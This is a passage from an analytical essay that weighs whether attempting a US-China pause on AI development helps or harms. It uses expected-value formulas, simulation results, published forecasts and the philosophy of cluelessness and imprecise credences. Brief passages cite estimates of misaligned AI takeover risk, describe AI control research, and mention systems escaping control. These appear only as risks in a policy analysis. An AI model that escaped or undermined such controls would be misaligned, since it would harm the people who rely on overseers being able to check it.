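The inputs also depend on each other. Two governments that distrust each other are less likely to agree on a pause, more likely to break it and probably more hostile afterwards, so a low p tends to come with a high q and a high L. The inputs also depend on the terms of the pause. Suppose campaigners can ask for a loose agreement, with a 20 percent chance of adoption and a 70 percent chance of collapse, or a strict one, with chances of 5 and 30 percent. If F is 1 and L is 5, the loose agreement is worth about 1.7 points and the strict one 0.8. If L is 20 instead, the loose agreement loses 0.4 points and the strict one gains 0.6.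 The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a campaign can be right to ask for a fragile pause if it expects collapses to be mild.

### How fragile the gain is

The 53 points depend on several of Gan's assumptions. The most important is that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them completes its takeoff. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 7 percent. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff, the same pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

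Under the assumption behind the second figure, the pause lowers the risk by 20 points, from 99 percent with a race to 79 percent. The gain looks like only one point if 79 percent is compared with 80 percent, but that is the risk from a race without the assumption.

The table compares several versions of the scenario. The last two columns are for the worst possible collapse, one that makes catastrophe certain, with F set to zero.

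| Scenario | Risk in a race | Risk after the pause | G | Largest possible L | Attempt pays until q reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause, first finisher ends both dangers | 80% | 27% | 53 | 20 | 73% |
| 24-month pause, first finisher ends both dangers | 80% | 7% | 73 | 20 | 78% |
| 24-month pause, each danger lasts until that country finishes | 99% | 79% | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 24-month pause, takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 87% | 26% | 61 | 13 | 82% |
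| 12-month pause, low initial risk | 28% | about 6% | 22 | 72 | 23% |

The last row uses Gan's lower-risk case, in which the leader's takeoff at full speed carries a 25 percent risk and a race carries 28 percent. Gan gives no figure for the pause in that case, so the 6 percent comes from assuming that the pause removes the same share of the total hazard as in the first row.

People who think a race would almost certainly end in disaster can tolerate a very high chance of collapse, because a collapse can hardly make things worse. People who think a race would probably go well have more to lose and less to gain. They may still favour an attempt, but they need some reason to think a collapse would be mild. In the last row, q can be as high as 81 percent if L is 5, but only 52 percent if L is 20.

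The 95 percent limit in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because failed campaigns can easily cancel so small a gain. If p is 10 percent and each failed campaign adds one percentage point of risk, the limit on q falls from 95 to 52 percent.

G also depends on what would happen without the attempt, which may not be a full race. Gan's rule for a steady domestic slowdown, for example, leaves a risk of 41 percent even if the follower races. If a government would otherwise adopt that rule, a 12-month mutual pause gains only 14 points. The attempt then does more good than harm only if q is below 74 percent when L is 5, or below 41 percent when L is 20. A campaign for a pause that would replace a workable domestic rule therefore needs a much lower chance of collapse to be worthwhile than one that would replace nothing.

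A second estimate of the gain has the same problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if developers make almost no effort, a difference of 68 percentage points. But Greenblatt also describes intermediate cases, such as the US government securing one to three years for safety work, or a leading company using a lead of two to nine months for it. If one of these would happen anyway, strong international cooperation would reduce the risk by less. The figures are also a judgement about a slow, managed takeoff, so they are only loosely comparable with Gan's simulation of a pause.

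Gan counts only catastrophe and notes that choosing the length of a pause also requires counting the harm from delay. Bostrom's model allows a rough estimate of that harm for people now alive, because it assumes they die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year until advanced AI arrives. In Gan's first scenario, 73 percent of futures avoid catastrophe after a 12-month pause, but about 2.5 percent of people die while waiting, which takes roughly 2 points off a gain of 53. The deduction grows with the length of the pause and could turn G negative for a pause that governments keep extending. Bostrom compares repeated extensions to a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water, because each time the date for resuming comes round, the immediate risk looks worse than another delay.

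### Collapses that still help

A single value of L covers both a pause that ends after three weeks and one that ends after three years, although the two would leave behind very different amounts of safety research and stocks of chips.

Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the takeoff can show how much the date matters. As before, the total hazard without a pause is 1.386 for one country developing alone, safety knowledge grows by *g* = 0.086 a month, and waiting carries a state hazard of *h* = 0.00235 a month. The pause ends in month *t*. Add a factor D for the damage a collapse does, so that D = 1.5 means that all later development is half again as dangerous as it would have been with the same safety knowledge and no collapse. Then

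H = (*h*/*g*)(1 − e^(−*gt*)) + 1.386 × D × e^(−*gt*)

The first term is the danger of waiting, and the second is the danger of everything after the pause.

| Month of collapse | Risk if the collapse does no damage | Risk if D = 1.5 | L if D = 1.5 | Damage that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 85% | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 80% | 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 57% | 71% | −4 | 66% |
| 12 | 40% | 53% | −22 | 177% |

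A negative L means that the collapsed pause left the world safer than no pause. With D at 1.5, L becomes negative once the pause has lasted about five months. A pause that collapses in its first weeks is dangerous because it provokes the rivals before anyone has learned much.

D would probably grow during a longer pause, though, because more chips would accumulate and secret projects would have more time. In this scenario, safety research halves the remaining danger about every eight months, so a later collapse is worse than an earlier one only if D doubles faster than that. Research speed in Gan's model doubles once a year, which is slower, but the stock of chips doubles every six months, which is faster. Nobody knows whether D would grow more like research speed or more like the stock of chips.

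Gan also simulates a case close to the worst kind of defection. The leader stops for 12 months, while the follower never stops and catches up just as the leader restarts. If the leader spends the year on safety research, the risk is 29 percent, compared with 80 percent in a race, so L is −51. The risk would have been 27 percent if both countries had stopped. The rival's cheating adds only two percentage points because nearly all the benefit comes from what the leader learns. If the leader instead uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns about safety only half as fast as usual and the risk is 71 percent, which is still lower than in a race.

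On those figures, the chance of collapse hardly matters, since an adopted pause is worth between 51 and 53 points whatever q is. This result is too favourable to rely on, because the simulation leaves out how the betrayal affects the leader's behaviour and doesn't count the harm of a government that cheated gaining control of AI. It also assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of development, and that whoever finishes first removes the danger from the other side.

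Without the last of these assumptions, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower's AI remains dangerous and the leader's research does little to protect against it. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the pause lowers the risk from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the pause lowers it from 94 to 47 percent. A pause that gets both countries to share safety methods before it collapses is therefore likely to have a much lower L than an equally long pause that only keeps their data centres idle.

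Because a pause might collapse in different ways, L in the formula should be the average over them, weighted by how likely each is. If D is 1.5 and half of all collapses come in the first month and half in the twelfth, L is the average of 10 and −22, which is −6. A collapse then helps on balance, and if F is zero, the attempt is worth making however likely collapse is. If nine tenths of collapses come in the first month instead, the average is about 7, and the attempt has a break-even point again. The chance of an early collapse can therefore matter more than the overall chance of collapse.

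### Whether a failed pause counts against pausing

Some supporters of a pause think this calculation is unfair. They say several of the dangers on Bostrom's list are ways of failing to get a pause. If companies move abroad or a signatory cheats, AI development hasn't stopped and the campaign has failed. They say the same of a compute overhang, because a proper pause would also halt progress in chips and algorithms and would last until there was broad agreement that it was safe to resume. They conclude that none of this shows that racing ahead is safer.

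This is correct as a defence of pausing itself. The harm from a broken agreement is not an argument against one that works, and it doesn't make G any smaller. A pause can also fail without leaving the world worse off than a race.

A campaigner can choose to campaign and a president can choose to negotiate, but whether a pause succeeds then depends on legislators, companies and rival governments. Someone who promises only the benefits of a successful pause ignores the attempts that fail. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* more usefully asks what would follow from trying for Plan A, which may be quite different from what the plan describes.

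Changing the definition of a pause doesn't change the result either. If p = 0.1, q = 0.5, L = 5 and F = 3, the attempt is worth 0.1 × (26.5 − 2.5) − 0.9 × 3, or −0.3 points, by the original formula. If only a pause that holds counts as a pause, the chance of getting one is 5 percent. The other 95 percent includes both the collapses and the campaigns that never produced a pause, with an average loss of about 3.1 points. The attempt is then worth 0.05 × 53 − 0.95 × 3.1, which is −0.3 again, because the harm of a collapse still counts against the attempt but is now part of F instead of L.

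The reply is stronger if campaigners can change course. They might push for a strict agreement, see what negotiators produce and oppose it if it exempts the armed forces or lets chips accumulate. The formula treats an attempt as one irreversible decision, so it undervalues an attempt that its supporters can abandon before the worst versions become law. How much this helps depends on whether they could stop it, and Leicht's account of the coalition behind the data-centre bill gives some reason to doubt that they could.

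Opponents of a pause can make the same mistake in reverse by comparing a bungled pause with a well-managed race, in which every company tests its models carefully and governments step in when they should. Testing and government intervention can fail too, and the estimate of what happens without an attempt should include those failures.

### What forecasters have published

Very few people have estimated p or q. The most relevant estimates come from the team behind Plan A. Friedman reports that its members individually give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, in addition to the roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. When it announced *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project called the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, and said it was plausible enough to aim for.

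Neither figure fits the formula exactly. The 48 percent is the chance of serious damage, which is not always collapse, and a deal that broke down in its ninth year might have served much of its purpose. The 3 to 15 percent is the chance that the plan happens at all, while the value of an attempt depends on how much trying raises that chance. The forecasters also wrote the plan, so they may be too hopeful about it, though their 48 percent estimate does not look especially optimistic.

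Other forecasts concern weaker or different events. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that the US and China would both belong to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 19 percent for 2030, 30 percent for 2035 and 40 percent for 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). Its forecasts that the two would sign such a treaty were higher, at 35, 58 and 70 percent for the same years (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*).

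The second set of forecasts was made before 2025, so some of the gap may reflect a change of mood rather than the wording. A treaty that only required the two countries to exchange reports on large training runs would count. A treaty that stopped those runs must be less likely, perhaps much less likely.

Markets and panels have forecast still narrower events. On 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). One company's pause, which might last days, is a poor guide to whether governments would order one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, as estimated by a panel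 of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. A government can restrict a release while training continues at full speed.

The 48 percent for Plan A seems to be the only published forecast of whether a pause would collapse once governments had adopted it. No one seems to have forecast L, the risk of catastrophe after a collapse compared with the risk if no pause is attempted.

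The Plan A figures at least show which unknowns matter most. This calculation uses 48 percent for q and Gan's values of 53 for G and 5 for L, although Gan's 12-month pause is a much smaller undertaking than Plan A. If p is 3 percent, the low end of the team's range, the attempt does harm when F is above 0.8 points. If p is 15 percent, the high end, F must be above 4.4 points. Raising L from 5 to 20 lowers these limits to about 0.6 and 3.2, so making a collapse four times as bad matters less than moving from one end of the team's range for p to the other. With adoption this unlikely, the most probable result of trying is a campaign that never leads to a pause, and nobody has published an estimate of how much harm that would do.

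## Whether uncertainty leaves the sign of an attempt undetermined

The break-even formula requires a single figure for q, the chance that an adopted pause collapses, and another for L, the loss if it does. Because there are so few forecasts, a careful person may decline to give a single figure for either. If they use a range for each instead, the formula may not determine whether an attempt does good or harm on average.

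### Ranges instead of single numbers

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who has watched a coin land heads about half the time over thousands of tosses has good grounds for a credence of 50 percent in heads. The same person might find 40 percent and 80 percent equally easy to defend as the probability that a pause between the United States and China would collapse. Answering 60 percent would suggest knowledge the person doesn't have.

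An imprecise credence represents this kind of belief by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a single probability to every relevant possibility. The set contains every function that fits the evidence, so one may put q at 40 percent and another at 80. On the usual view, one option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it the higher expected value. If the functions disagree, neither option is better, but that doesn't make them equally good.

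Suppose someone puts q anywhere from 30 to 95 percent and L anywhere from 5 to 50 points, and accepts Gan's 53 points for G, the gain from a pause that holds. Once a government has adopted the pause, its expected value in points is:

| | L = 5 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 30% | +35.6 | +22.1 |
| q = 95% | −2.1 | −44.9 |

The values range from about +36 to about −45, so the pause is neither better nor worse than no pause. If only catastrophe counts, L is at most 20, but the values still range from +36 to −16.

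Accounting for campaigns that fail narrows the range, but the attempt could still do good or harm overall. If the chance of adoption is between 3 and 15 percent, as Plan A's team thinks, and a failed campaign does between 0 and 3 points of harm, the attempt is worth between +5.3 and −9.3 points.

### The difference from a tie

Someone who puts q at 51.5 percent and L at 50 gets an expected value very close to zero. Trying and not trying are then about equally good, so any small advantage decides between them. If the campaign were certain to bring in money for safety research worth one point, trying would be better.

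That extra point makes no difference to someone with the ranges above. The values now run from +37 to −44, so the attempt is still better on some functions and worse on others. A sure benefit would have to be worth about 45 points to make the attempt better on all of them, and a sure cost about 36 points to make it worse on all of them.

Even knowing the true value of q might not settle the sign. If q were below 51 percent, the adopted pause would be better than no pause for every L in the range, and if q were above 91 percent, it would be worse for every L. Between those values, the sign would still depend on L.

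### Ten assumptions about safety research

Those ranges are invented, but a similar disagreement appears in simulations of slower AI development. Since nobody knows how productive safety research is, Gan tested several rules under ten different assumptions about it. In every version, development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, companies obey the rule, and the rule delays AI by up to a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the risk in six of the ten versions. A negative number means the rule raises the risk.

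| Assumption about safety research | Risk ceiling | Compute floors | Pause, freed compute goes to safety | Pause, all compute serves customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 10.5 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 |
| A quarter as productive | −24.5 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| Half as productive | −20.8 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −23.9 | 58.6 | 48.7 | 12.3 |
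| Three times as productive by the end of the takeoff | 65.0 | 63.2 | 55.3 | 13.4 |
| Productivity grows with compute | 73.7 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 16.6 |

The risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard, lowers the risk by 73.7 points in one version and raises it by 24.5 in another. Most of the delay it causes comes late in the takeoff. If safety research is weak, those extra months add more danger than the research removes. If research becomes more productive as models improve or compute grows, the late delay is very valuable.

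The sign can even depend on whether the danger of AI is rescaled when another assumption changes. In a separate test, Gan kept the ceiling at its original level and made safety research half as productive. If the danger is rescaled so that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, the ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points. But if each model is as dangerous as before, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points.

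If the ten versions stand for ten probability functions, the ceiling is neither better nor worse than full speed. Both kinds of pause are better than full speed, because they lower the risk in all ten versions. A pause lowers it by between 20.8 and 67.8 points if the freed compute goes to safety research, and by between 6.4 and 16.7 points if it goes to serving customers. Not knowing how well safety research works therefore does not by itself leave the sign of a pause undetermined.

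This agreement depends on which versions Gan included. In all ten, safety research is at least a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the pause holds, and step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. In the earlier calculation on compute overhang, where safety research achieves nothing and step hazard rises with the square of speed, a year's pause raises the risk from 75 to 78 percent. Adding that version to the set would end the agreement, even if the pause were certain to hold.

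### Cluelessness

Philosophers call it cluelessness when nobody can tell whether an action does more good than harm once all its consequences are counted. They worried about this problem before anyone applied it to AI. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) separates simple sources of the problem from complex ones.

A diplomat who misses a train may meet a stranger, and the accidents that follow may start a war or prevent one. For all anyone knows, such accidents are as likely to help as to harm, and Greaves argues that it is reasonable to treat them as cancelling out. But in complex cases, there are systematic reasons to expect benefit and systematic reasons to expect harm, and they don't mirror each other. A pause gives researchers time but also lets chips accumulate, and we can't appeal to symmetry to show that these effects are equally large.

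*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. If so, people would be clueless even about the effects of missing a train. That would put nearly every decision in doubt, but it wouldn't make a pause any easier to judge.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen argues that it isn't obvious whether a donor who cares about everyone's good impartially should give to the Against Malaria Foundation or Make-A-Wish. According to a *Summary* of the paper, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about every $5,000 it receives, while Make-A-Wish spends an average of about $7,500 to grant an ill child's wish. But saving children may change birth rates for generations, for example, and the effects of that could outweigh the lives saved. If the donor's credences about those effects are imprecise,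 some of the probability functions that represent them may favour Make-A-Wish.

Many people would conclude that something must be wrong with the reasoning. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists Mogensen among the critics who hold that some actions are so obviously better that any argument to the contrary must fail. Even if this reply works for malaria, it doesn't help with a pause, because it isn't obvious whether trying for one is better.

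### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The functions in a set can only cover possibilities that someone has described. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this makes cluelessness worse. There are some possible consequences that no one has thought of, and others that people can describe only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI leaves people nothing and futures in which it gives them one percent of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni would give each outline a range of values and call one strategy better than another only if it does better under every way of filling in the details.

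DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. This research might lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one, perhaps because companies become complacent. It might also make a war between great powers more likely. DiGiovanni says the numbers are invented, and finds that the research is beneficial under some of them and harmful under others.

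Such work is reliably good only if the result it aims at would be an improvement and the work brings that result about without doing greater harm elsewhere. Most of the damage from a collapsed pause concerns the second condition. Someone can be certain that slower AI development would be safer without knowing whether a campaign for a pause would slow it down.

Bostrom's list of fourteen ways a pause could do harm shows why unknown effects are hard to handle. If someone thinks of a fifteenth, it could be just one more item or a sign that there are many more to find, depending on how people came up with the list. Opponents of regulation notice ways it can backfire while campaigners notice benefits, and nobody knows which bias is stronger. DiGiovanni argues that people can't keep assuming the unknown effects cancel out once they discover a new one, because the discovery also changes what they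 should expect of those still unknown.

DiGiovanni's argument concerns the good of everyone in the universe for all time, including possible dealings with alien civilisations. The probability of a catastrophe on Earth in the next few decades is a narrower question, and there is some evidence about it. DiGiovanni also quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think that any plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for work on AI risk. But they are writing about efforts that reduce the risk, and the dispute here is over whether an attempted pause reduces it.

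### Whether to settle on one number anyway

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that rational people should have precise credences. His argument uses a pair of bets, adapted here to a pause. Bet A pays $15 if the pause collapses and costs $10 if it holds. Bet B pays $15 if the pause holds and costs $10 if it collapses. Someone takes or refuses Bet A and is then offered Bet B.

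With q between 30 and 95 percent, A is worth between −$2.50 and +$13.75, and B is worth between −$8.75 and +$7.50. Each bet has a positive expected value under some of the functions and a negative one under others, so refusing either bet is permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5, because exactly one of the bets must pay. A person with a single value of q never makes this mistake, since A is worth taking whenever q is above 40 percent and B whenever it is below 60.

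The best reply is to compare whole plans. Taking both bets earns $5 under every function, so it is better than taking neither, and someone who knows that both are coming can follow that plan. The problem returns only if we accept decision-tree separability, the principle that a person who has refused A must judge B as if A had never been offered. A related argument, that people with incomplete preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves them poorer, relies on the same principle, which DiGiovanni finds far less plausible than the case for suspending judgement. The reply works for the bets, but it requires people to let past refusals affect their later choices. A government deciding whether to fund inspection technology, open talks and sign a treaty would likewise have to consider the three steps together.

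Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number to choose. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* reproduces a description of the precise view, on which each rational person settles on credences "by whatever means" and then follows expected value. People with the same evidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions. If L is 50, an adopted pause is worth +1.5 points to someone who puts q at 50 percent and −29.4 points to someone who puts it at 80 percent.

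The estimated value of an adopted pause depends on which kind of midpoint is used. With q at 62.5 percent and L at 27.5, the midpoints of their ranges, the pause is worth +2.7 points. Using the geometric mean of 5 and 50 for L instead, about 15.8, raises that to +10. If the chance of adoption is 10 percent and a failed campaign does 3 points of harm, the attempt is harmful under both estimates, at −2.4 and −1.7 points.

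*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) offers a compromise, in which a credence is a single number but is fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. Suppose someone thinks the true q is equally likely to be 30 or 95 percent and puts L at 27.5. Going ahead with a pause is worth +2.7 points on average. Finding out q first, and going ahead only if it is 30 percent, is worth 14.4. The information is therefore worth almost 12 points, so there is good reason to pay for better forecasts before launching a campaign, as long as the opportunity doesn't disappear in the meantime.

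DiGiovanni objects that even if a single number is easy to produce, the evidence gives no reason to prefer it to many others. DiGiovanni also doesn't accept that precise credences lead to better decisions in practice, because judging which decisions are better already requires a probability distribution. That objection is strong for the fate of the universe, which nobody can check, but weaker for q, because people can score forecasters on whether treaties last and whether governments keep their promises.

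### How wide the range should be

People who accept ranges can still object to very wide ones. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard criticises the idea that someone with no relevant evidence should have a credence spread from 0 to 1, arguing that it conflicts with plausible judgements about which things are more likely than others and can prevent people from learning from experience.

If the set includes functions with every degree of resistance to new evidence, observing more pauses would hardly narrow it. One function might put q, the probability that a pause collapses, at 95 percent, as if that figure rested on 19 collapsed pauses and one that held. If the next ten pauses all held, q would fall to 63 percent under that function. Another function might also start at 95 percent, but as if the figure rested on 9,500 collapses and 500 successes. After the same ten pauses, it would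 still put q at 94.9 percent.

The verdict also depends too much on where the set's boundary is drawn. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that plausibility fades gradually, with no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable functions. Whether an extreme function belongs to the set can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice, yet that one function can stop an option from counting as better even when all the others favour it. In the example, suppose L is at most 20. If the highest acceptable q is 72 percent, every function favours the adopted pause. If it is 74 percent, some don't, and the pause no longer counts as better.

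DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary, but replies that choosing a single number is more arbitrary. This is a fair defence of using a range, but it doesn't justify one so wide that no evidence could settle anything.

Evidence might narrow the range. Someone who trusted the Plan A team's estimate of 48 percent would favour an adopted pause by 3.6 points even with L at 50, but that estimate is one team's judgement of its own plan. Data on how long earlier arms agreements lasted, including those that lapsed quietly, might rule out the highest values of q, though AI differs from the weapons those agreements covered.

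L is harder to narrow because nobody can observe the world in which there was no attempt. Its upper limit also depends on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with a catastrophe, which forecasting can't determine. People who count only catastrophe don't have to make that comparison, but they still need q to be below the break-even point of 73 percent, which is a substantial claim about two rival governments.

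### Whether doubt favours doing nothing

Uncertainty about whether a pause would help is not a reason against trying, because the disagreement prevents ranking either option above the other. Campaigning against a pause is therefore no better justified than campaigning for one. If the example starts from a pause that has already been adopted, giving it up is worth anywhere from −36 to +45 points.

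Defenders of caution might answer that a campaign is sure to cost money and effort, while its benefits are doubtful. In the example, a sure cost of less than about 36 points can't make the adopted pause worse under every function, just as a small sure benefit can't make it better under every function. They might also say that whoever wants to change course has to prove their case. Supporters of a pause can reply that this applies to AI companies too, since they are changing the world faster than anyone who wants them to stop.

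A better argument for holding back is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This doesn't depend on which option has the higher expected value, so it can still guide someone whose credences don't settle that question. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about honesty and compassion, which remain reasons to act even for people who are clueless about total consequences. But the argument doesn't clearly favour doing nothing, because a government that breaks the peace by mishandling a pause causes harm, and so does a company that builds a system that escapes control.

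DiGiovanni argues that having to choose doesn't give people a reason to think either option is better, so their choice need not reveal which one they believe is better. For example, a legislator may vote for a pause to keep a promise to constituents without believing that the pause's expected effect is good.

### Leaving out what nobody can judge

Another response, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. This matches how people usually act. A doctor, for example, treats a patient without asking whether the patient's great-grandchildren will start a war. Bracketing would also explain why a donor should prefer saving a child from malaria, since the child's survival is a clear benefit and the effects on distant generations are unknown. DiGiovanni says that someone who accepts this reasoning should arguably prioritize causes with nearer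 benefits.

Bracketing gives no clear answer on a pause, because the result depends heavily on which uncertain effects one leaves out. Nobody can measure the damage from a collapse, so a supporter might set it aside and count only the benefits of extra safety research. But nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk either. An opponent could set that aside, count only the delay to medicine and the danger of living longer with existing models, and reach the opposite conclusion.

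Dividing the effects by date is no easier, because the catastrophe that a pause might prevent and the one that its collapse might cause could both happen within the next decade. The donor, by contrast, can separate a child's survival now from the birth rate in two hundred years. The gain and the loss are also possible results of the same pause, so leaving out either would make the assessment one-sided. Bracketing might still be useful for effects that are equally uncertain whatever governments do, such as what people will value in a thousand years.

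### Other rules for choosing

The rule that one option is better only if every function agrees leaves open what to do when they disagree. The rule known as maximality permits any option unless some other option is better under every function. Maximin compares the lowest expected value that any function gives to each option, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Minimax regret compares how much each option could lose by being the wrong choice, and picks the one with the smallest possible loss. Applied to the example, with q between 30 and 95 percent, they recommend:

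| Rule | L between 5 and 50 | L between 5 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Maximin | No pause (0 is better than −45) | No pause (0 is better than −16) |
| Minimax regret | No pause (it could lose 36, a pause 45) | Pause (it could lose 16, no pause 36) |

The option that minimax regret recommends changes when the highest L falls below about 40. Someone who uses this rule therefore has to consider how large the damage is, but doesn't need the functions to agree.

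Maximin favours not pausing in the example only because the risk of catastrophe from a race is fixed at 80 percent. Suppose the set also includes a scenario in which a race ends in catastrophe 99 percent of the time and a two-year pause lowers that to 79. If only catastrophe counts, a collapse can add at most one point to the 99 percent risk, by making catastrophe certain. Even then, with q at 95 percent, the risk with the pause is 98.95 percent, compared with 99 without it. These are now the worst cases for the two options, so maximin narrowly favours the pause. Because maximin compares only worst cases, its recommendation can change when someone becomes more pessimistic about racing.

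*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to DiGiovanni, applies a worst-case rule to pausing AI and finds a tie, because the worst case is disaster with or without a pause. Without a pause, companies build and deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices. With a pause, reckless developers build such systems anyway, and responsible developers release everything they have built up when the pause ends. The tie comes from comparing the worst outcomes without their probabilities, whereas maximin compares the worst expected values.

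The essay suggests breaking the tie by asking how far practical measures could improve each worst case. Without a pause, companies could test their models more thoroughly and release them in stages. During a pause, governments could agree on safety rules and use the time to build better tools. The essay leaves open which measures would help more. Its suggestion is most useful for designing a pause, since requiring safety research from the first day, or freezing new chips, would make the pause's worst case less bad.

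Gan's ten versions show that decision rules can disagree even when nobody doubts that slowing down helps. Among the policies Gan tested, maximin chooses the pause that moves freed compute to safety research, which lowers the risk by at least 20.8 points in every version. Minimax regret chooses compute floors, because they are never more than 5.5 points worse than the best policy, while that pause can be 9.9 points worse. The risk ceiling does badly under both decision rules, since it can fall 82.5 points short of the best policy.

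### Speed limits that follow the evidence

A regulator may be more uncertain about AI companies than about AI itself. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the policy with the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what a company has learned or how willing it is to take risks. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling it up is irreversible, so being cautious now preserves the option to stop later.

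Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to bring society 10 points of benefit or 12 points of harm a year for two years. Nobody can withdraw it after deployment, but waiting one year will reveal whether it is beneficial or harmful. Deploying it at once has an expected value of −2. Waiting, and then deploying it for the second year only if it is beneficial, has an expected value of +5. But a company that enjoys all of the benefit and suffers a quarter of the harm expects +7 from deploying at once and +5 from waiting, so it won't wait unless someone forces it to.

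Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. At each date, the company may scale the technology only as far as the regulator would have if it controlled the technology directly, given what the regulator has learned so far. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap in case bad news arrives, and the proof shows that society is then at least as well off as on the regulator's own path.

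The second result is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace. The regulator would have reason to replace a policy if, at some later point, another would do at least as well against every possible kind of company and better against some. This test resembles the requirement that every function in a set agree before one option counts as better.

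The speed limit remains the best policy when the model also allows a technology to become safer over time, for instance through safety research. A pause fits the model if it is a cap that stays fixed until the regulator has learned enough to raise it. A pause of exactly three years does not fit, because it would neither end early after good news nor continue after bad news.

The guarantee covers ignorance about the company, but not every kind of uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator starts with a single probability that the technology is dangerous, which someone with imprecise credences wouldn't give. They also assume that the regulator can enforce the cap, has no foreign rival and never changes its goals. The result therefore helps a government decide how to run a pause that it can sustain, but not whether to attempt one that a rival might break or the next government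 might abandon.
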